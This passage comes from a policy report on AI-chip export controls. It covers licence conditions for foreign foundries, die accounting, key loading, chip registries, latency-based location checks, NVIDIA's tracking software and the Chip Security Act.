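Accelerators are also easier to control than satellites. *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies*, a paper from CSET at Georgetown University, concludes that the satellite controls delayed rivals without stopping them, and that such controls work best when production is concentrated in a few places. France could build a competing satellite in the 2000s, whereas no foundry outside Taiwan could quickly replace TSMC. Even a chip without American parts would fall under the EAR if it was made using an American machine. A buyer trying to avoid American rules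 entirely would probably have to buy from Huawei, which is already short of dies and memory.

### Terms that need no reclassification

BIS can attach conditions to licences under the EAR, so it could borrow much of the ITAR's production system while leaving accelerators on the Commerce list. These terms would transfer most easily:

- The authorisation would name the site and the work it covers, and a move to another plant would need approval.
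- Subcontractors, such as packaging and testing companies, would accept the same conditions as the foundry.
- The foundry could use a layout only for the designer's orders, and would return or destroy the layout and masks afterwards.
- The foundry would regularly report how many chips it made of each design and who received them.
- Obligations to protect designs and account for chips would survive the end of the contract, which would avoid the argument that South Korea used over the M-16.

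BIS could also improve on the ITAR by asking for the verification plan before it approves a factory rather than afterwards, when it is harder to insist on changes.

A fixed production cap would be a poor fit because demand for accelerators changes quickly. Requiring an estimate of quantity would be more useful. If NVIDIA told BIS how many dies it had ordered, BIS could ask for an explanation when a foundry reported a much larger number, and neither company would need permission to expand. The ITAR's limits on customers should not apply to chips. Nor should its requirement that every new design be approved, since BIS could instead approve a factory for a class of chips.

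NVIDIA usually doesn't need a licence to send a layout to Taiwan, so BIS has no licence to attach these conditions to. BIS could require one for sending accelerator designs to any foreign factory and exempt plants that accept the terms. The AI Diffusion Rule had a similar structure, in which the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception carried an accounting condition. Taiwan would probably dislike a new licence requirement, but a plant that qualified for the exemption could receive new designs without waiting for approval.

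BIS can require TSMC, as a licence condition, to keep records and share them with the agency, but American officials would still need Taiwan's permission to inspect the plant and check those records against the wafers there.

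## What safeguards would a foreign AI-chip factory need?

A licence condition protects a foreign plant only if it changes how people there handle design files, dies and keys. Useful safeguards begin with the chip's layout and continue after the finished processor reaches a data centre. They reduce the risks of access and diversion, but not the risk to supply.

### Design files and staff

NVIDIA could require TSMC to keep the readable copy of a chip's layout on a few computers with no internet or remote access, in a room where phones are banned. Two people would approve every copy that leaves the room, and TSMC would delete the layout and destroy the masks when production ends. TSMC would run the system and NVIDIA would audit it under their contract. Similar precautions would have hindered the employees who leaked TSMC's 2nm process data.

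Someone might alter the layout rather than copy it. NVIDIA can send the file with a *hash*, a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if anyone edits them. TSMC can use the hash to confirm that the file arrived intact, but not to detect later tampering, because TSMC deliberately distorts the pattern before making masks, which also changes the hash. To catch later tampering, engineers would have to simulate what the masks will print and compare the result with the original layout, preferably on computers that the mask team doesn't control.

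Staff vetting would cover anyone who handles layouts, masks, process recipes or key-loading equipment. The foundry can check employment history and finances, but only the host government can search police and intelligence records. Vetting is better at excluding people with known ties to a foreign intelligence service than at predicting who will do a favour for a former colleague. Chen Li-ming got much of his information through such favours.

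Access logs help detect theft by people who have already passed vetting, although TSMC took nearly two years to discover the 2nm leak through its logs. Requiring a physical security key or fingerprint check at login would make it harder to use a colleague's password. The foundry could also send each chip design company the log entries for that company's files, so that NVIDIA, for example, wouldn't depend on TSMC to notice a theft. Neither measure stops an engineer who opens a file for legitimate work and remembers what is in it.

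### Die accounting

Die accounting should catch a foundry that understates its yield to hide good dies. Suppose one finishes 10,000 wafers of an accelerator with 60 candidate dies on each. The true yield is 70%, but someone reports 68%. These figures are illustrative:

| | True | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wafers | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Candidate dies | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| Yield | 70% | 68% |
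| Good dies | 420,000 | 408,000 |
| Rejects | 180,000 | 192,000 |

The false report hides 12,000 good dies. At two dies per processor, as in NVIDIA's Rubin, that is enough for 6,000 processors, which would fill about 83 of the company's largest racks.

An auditor could hardly detect this from the yield figure alone. Commercial yields range from 30% to over 80% depending on the chip's design and size, according to *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026), which describes chips for a particle detector. The detector team expected more than 90% of its own chips to be fully functional, but only 85.88% were. A project making light sensors for a dark-matter experiment planned for a yield of 80% and achieved 93.2%, according to *Quality Assurance and Quality Control of the 26 m² SiPM production* (2024). Both forecasts missed by more than the two percentage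 points in the example, even though both products are far simpler than an accelerator.

Random differences between wafers would mostly average out over 10,000 of them. The auditor's main difficulty is having no independent figure for what the yield should be, and counting the rejected dies can provide one. If a thief has removed 12,000 good dies and recorded them as faulty, the plant's records will show 192,000 rejects, but only 180,000 will be there, so a count would expose the theft.

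A more careful thief would replace the missing dies with dummies, or leave the good dies among the rejects and collect them later. Either way, 12,000 of the 192,000 dies in the pile, or 6.25%, would not be genuine rejects. If the auditor retested 50 dies chosen at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 12,000 would be:

1 − 0.9375⁵⁰ ≈ 96%

To interpret the retest, the auditor needs the original test data, which should show where each die sat on its wafer and why it failed. The data should go straight from the test machines to the designer, before anyone at the plant can edit them. They should include the raw measurements and any change to the pass mark, because a stricter pass mark can turn good dies into rejects without anyone falsifying the records. In the light-sensor project, one statistical test removed about 5% of the sensors, and the team discarded roughly another 1% as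 a precaution.

The records also need a category for dies that partly work. About 4% of the detector chips had minor faults in some input channels but otherwise worked. A smuggler might well want an accelerator die with similar faults, even if NVIDIA wouldn't use it in a Rubin GPU.

All of these counts start with the number of wafers, so they can still balance even if the plant secretly processes extra wafers. At 42 good dies per wafer, making 12,000 extra dies would take 286 extra wafers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests looking for undeclared purchases of materials and machines, backed up by video surveillance and perimeter monitoring. Purchase records might reveal a secret production line but would probably not reveal 286 extra wafers, which is less than 0.2% of the 165,000 a month that TSMC plans to process at 3nm. The lithography machines'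 logs of how often each mask was used would be a better check.

The foundry, test house and packaging company would each keep their own counts, and the designer would reconcile them. Dividing the work between companies makes theft harder to hide, since a thief at TSMC would also need the records at KYEC or Amkor to match. An outside auditor would check samples. Weekly counts would give investigators a much better chance of recovering stolen dies than the six-monthly counts in the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception.

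### Destroying the rejects

A plant can have good reasons to keep faulty dies. The detector team used its failed chips to practise gluing and attaching wires, which didn't require working chips. A foundry also studies failures to improve its process. The reject records therefore have to show who took each die and whether it came back.

A witness from the designer or an outside auditor would count the remaining rejected dies, choose some for retesting, and then watch a machine crush the dies. The witness matters because someone could divert chips from a disposal site and falsely report them as melted, as the nuclear-verification paper warns. Supervised destruction would not stop anyone from stealing dies before they are counted as rejects.

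### Loading keys

The designer could keep the key that signs chips' identity certificates in a sealed device at the factory and limit how many certificates the device can issue. In the example above, 420,000 good dies make at most 210,000 two-die processors, so the device should issue no more than 210,000 certificates, and fewer if some processors fail in packaging. Starting the device would require two people from different companies, and it would send its log to the designer's headquarters. This would reduce the risk of counterfeit chips passing as genuine and give the designer another number to compare with the die count.

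A quota doesn't stop someone from copying a chip's secret key while the equipment is loading it. A chip that generated its own key wouldn't need this step, but the factory would still have to confirm that the certificate request came from a genuine chip. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) mentions another possibility, physical unclonable functions, but says they need more research. These identify a chip by tiny accidental differences in its circuitry. A stolen chip can still run without a certificate, and CNAS also warned that commercial chip security isn't usually designed to resist a well-resourced attacker who has the chip in hand.

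### A register of chips

Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS run a registry tying each chip's serial number to a certificate, an owner and a site. The agency already receives export filings, but these add up what sellers have shipped and don't show what is in a building today. BIS does require inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres it has approved in advance under its Data Center Validated End User programme.

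Ansari rates a registry as achievable in the near term and notes that fewer than two dozen plants made chips below 14nm in 2023, so entries would have to begin at only a few sites. The packaging plant should create each processor's entry, so that the registry also covers processors that disappear before the first sale.

Serial numbers are easy to fake, as the stickers in the Super Micro case showed. Avellar and Grunewald therefore suggest using them for a first check and then verifying a powered-on chip's identity cryptographically. They also propose random recalls, in which BIS would name a few serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office. Officials would check and return the chips, and BIS could lend replacements in the meantime.

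This would probably disrupt data centres very little. In one study, a computing centre with 1,056 A100 and H100 processors replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of failures. Meeting the short deadline is weaker evidence than it seems, because a smuggler could fly one chip from Shenzhen to Bangkok within 48 hours. Doing so repeatedly for chips that BIS chose at random would be much harder.

### Outside inspection

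An inspector could choose a batch of wafers at random and follow it through testing, packaging and shipment. The inspector would count the rejects and compare the certificates issued with the processors made. Ansari reports that inspecting chip plants needs some further research but no fundamentally new technology. The foundry would want to keep inspectors away from process recipes and other customers' designs, so they would have to work mainly from counts and samples.

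Finding enough inspectors is also difficult. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think this would not fully make up for the agency's lack of resources. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors, but no accreditation system exists yet. An auditor chosen and paid by the factory would have a reason to be lenient, so BIS or the chip designer should appoint the auditor.

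Video is cheaper than a visit, but the paper rates it less effective. The paper describes fixed cameras, each in view of another and each with a built-in certificate to show that its pictures come from that camera. AI can now produce convincing live video, so the auditor would also ask staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack. The procedures were written for data centres, but a packaging plant could use them too.

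Inspectors can also focus too much on the sites they know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because it relied on inspections of known facilities. Inspectors could likewise count every die correctly at TSMC's main packaging plant and still miss dies packaged elsewhere.

### Locating a chip by the delay in its reply

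After sale, a chip's owner can show roughly where it is by having it answer messages from servers at known places, called *landmarks*. The check works like this:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back. The number is new each time, so nobody can reuse an old reply.
3. The landmark measures how long the round trip took.
4. It converts that time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
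5. Other landmarks repeat the check, and the chip must lie inside all the resulting circles.

The conversion is:

Maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

A signal travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows a one-way distance of about 100 kilometres. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres by fibre, and within 1,500 kilometres even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there. A reply after 40 milliseconds proves much less, because the chip could be in Shenzhen or on a congested network in Malaysia.

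Burga estimates in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* that location checks are accurate to within tens to hundreds of miles, which is usually enough to tell Malaysia from mainland China but not one building from another. If a buyer in Kuala Lumpur illegally passed a server to a Chinese company's office in the same city, the check would not detect it.

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) tested location bounds of this kind on a processor in a cloud data centre. The timings ruled out nine of 11 false data-centre locations and accepted the true one. One of the 169 measuring stations that replied gave an impossible result, apparently because its owner had registered the wrong location. The method discarded that result because it disagreed with the others. Catching a smuggler who is actively trying to evade detection is harder than ruling out false locations.

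A smuggler could exploit the extra time that a location check must allow for network delays. If replies from chips that really are in Malaysia sometimes take 30 milliseconds, the landmark in Singapore has to accept a 30-millisecond reply. A chip in Shenzhen on a direct private fibre line could reply in about 26 milliseconds and pass. Avellar and Grunewald warn of this, and of attackers who take control of a landmark and falsify its timings. More landmarks near high-risk countries would allow tighter time limits. A copied key would defeat the check completely, so the method also depends on how the factory loaded the keys.

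The smuggler could also disconnect the chip. Burga argues that this would still help BIS, because a chip that stops responding gives investigators somewhere to look. But some legitimate data centres also have no outside connection, and they would need inspections instead. The check also can't work while chips are in a truck or a warehouse, which is when many known diversions began.

The cost is small compared with the price of the chips and would be trivial for NVIDIA, though estimates differ. Avellar and Grunewald estimate less than $1 million for the firmware and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Ansari, citing the same earlier research, puts setup and maintenance over several years at less than $1 million.

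### NVIDIA's tracking software

An early version of the delay check has worked on H100s. NVIDIA also now has a product, Fleet Intelligence, that can report where its processors are. It began in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres. Customers install a program that sends server data to NVIDIA's cloud service. Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the tool could do little against smuggling while operators were free to decline it.

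NVIDIA has since made the software harder to decline. In November 2026 it began requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to use the software if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 processors and that NVIDIA will also inspect customers' sites after delivery. Even if all of those processors were B200s, they would make up only about 1% of the computing power that Epoch AI expects NVIDIA to ship in 2026.

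The software can confirm cryptographically that Blackwell and Vera Rubin hardware is genuine. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that NVIDIA hasn't said when the requirement takes effect or how it will verify locations during audits, and TechRadar found no stated penalties. The software also runs on the operator's own servers, and Rajaraman and colleagues object that the operator can therefore disable or remove it. NVIDIA can treat either as a warning sign but can't switch the chips off.

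### Putting a radio in the chip

Rajaraman and colleagues propose a design called 5G CATS that avoids the operator's servers. A 5G radio in the processor's package would answer challenges through a private mobile-phone cell at each approved site. A licensed carrier would run the cell, so the chip's owner couldn't simply declare the chip's location.

Delays on ordinary 5G vary too much to reliably detect relays over shorter distances. In simulations, round trips without a relay took about 27 to 57 milliseconds, so a relay's added delay could go unnoticed. A low-latency version of 5G narrowed the spread to 2.60 milliseconds, equivalent to roughly 260 kilometres of fibre. The system then rejected every reply relayed from 300 kilometres away, whereas with ordinary 5G it did so only at 2,000 kilometres.

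The radio would also control whether the chip could run. Each successful check would give the chip a short-lived *lease*, and the chip would stop calculating if the lease ran out before the next success. The time limit on replies rejects about one in 1,000 from a compliant chip, so a single failure would only pause the chip. Nine or more failures in 1,000 checks would mark it as suspicious. A compliant chip should fail that often by chance in only about one in a million sets of 1,000 checks.

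All these results come from a simulation with one device and no other traffic, while a real cell might serve thousands of chips. The simulation did not include the comparison with the carrier's own records, which is meant to stop an attacker from imitating an approved cell. The design also needs a new chip package, so it could not help with processors already in use.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure that could be added to existing accelerators and would disable the chip if anyone broke in. It estimates one to two years for development and another for mass production and retrofitting. Nobody appears to have built one at scale.

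### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of check on exported AI chips. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have required location verification on these chips within 180 days, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the Senate had included the Act in its version of the annual defence bill by November.

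On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose approval the measure needed agreed to include it in the final defence bill, according to people familiar with the talks cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. As of 5 December it was not yet law, and Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

A detailed text from June is the best guide to the likely terms, since Eastland reports that the Act changed little in the final negotiations. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican sponsor, offered it to the House as *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for data-centre AI chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. On-site audits would qualify, as would periodic statements from a reliable American company that it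 still controls its chips. Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and keep a record of every chip's location and user. It could waive the rules if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other export controls couldn't deal with rival foreign chips.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act say existing controls have not stopped smuggling. Representative Moolenaar cites the House China committee's finding that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used restricted NVIDIA chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that chips can already prove their identity remotely, so a software update could add location checks without introducing new hardware weaknesses. NBC News reported that several companies signed a letter supporting the Act, including GeoComply, which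 sells location-checking technology and could gain business from it.

The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) opposes blanket requirements for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms". The trade group, which represents NVIDIA and AMD among others, says they would be complex and costly and would damage foreign trust in American chips.

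The association's feasibility objection has become much weaker since March. A leading company in the industry now requires foreign customers to install tracking software, and the June text accepts audits where software won't work. The association is still right that nobody has shown how well location checks resist a determined smuggler across millions of chips. Landmarks are estimated to cost very little, though regular audits and repairs to failed checks would cost data-centre operators more.

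The objection about trust is harder to answer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that attackers who found a flaw in the mechanism might locate chips in sensitive government systems or disable them. It was criticising an earlier Senate text, which told officials to study ways of changing how stolen chips function. The June text says that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch or physical changes to hardware for location checks, but it doesn't clearly forbid Commerce from requiring them. A lease system such as 5G CATS would go well beyond what the June text requires.

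Even a perfectly secure tracking mechanism could worry a foreign government that didn't want Washington keeping a record of its computers. DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that a mandate would suggest growing American control over the technology. Burga favours looser export rules for chips with security features, which might make tracking more acceptable to buyers. Under the June text, Commerce would be asked to recommend where such chips could face fewer restrictions, which is a small step in that direction.

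The Act would do little inside the factory. Under the June text, the security requirements don't apply to a company that only fabricates chips for others, as TSMC does. Commerce could ask manufacturers for information to complete its record, but the text doesn't require anyone to reconcile dies, destroy rejects or control key loading. BIS would have to impose those controls through licence conditions, or chip designers would have to write them into their contracts.

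| Safeguard | Main risk reduced | Who would run it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated computers and deletion of layouts | Access | Foundry, audited by the designer | Proposed; deletion rules in use for weapons drawings |
| Staff vetting and access logs | Access | Foundry, with the host government | Logs in use at TSMC; sharing them with designers proposed |
| Die accounting | Access and diversion | Foundry, test house, packager and designer | Simple counts in use; independent reconciliation proposed |
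| Supervised destruction of rejects | Diversion | Packager, with an outside witness | Proposed |
| Controlled loading of keys | Access | Designer, at the factory | Key loading in use; quotas with outside checks proposed |
| Chip registry and random recalls | Diversion | BIS | Proposed |
| Outside inspection | Access and diversion | BIS or accredited auditors | In use for some buyers; proposed for foundries |
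| Location checks by software | Diversion | Designer, with data-centre operators | Demonstrated; NVIDIA's tracking software in use at some sites |
| Location checks by 5G radio | Diversion | Regulator and mobile carrier | Proposed; simulated only |
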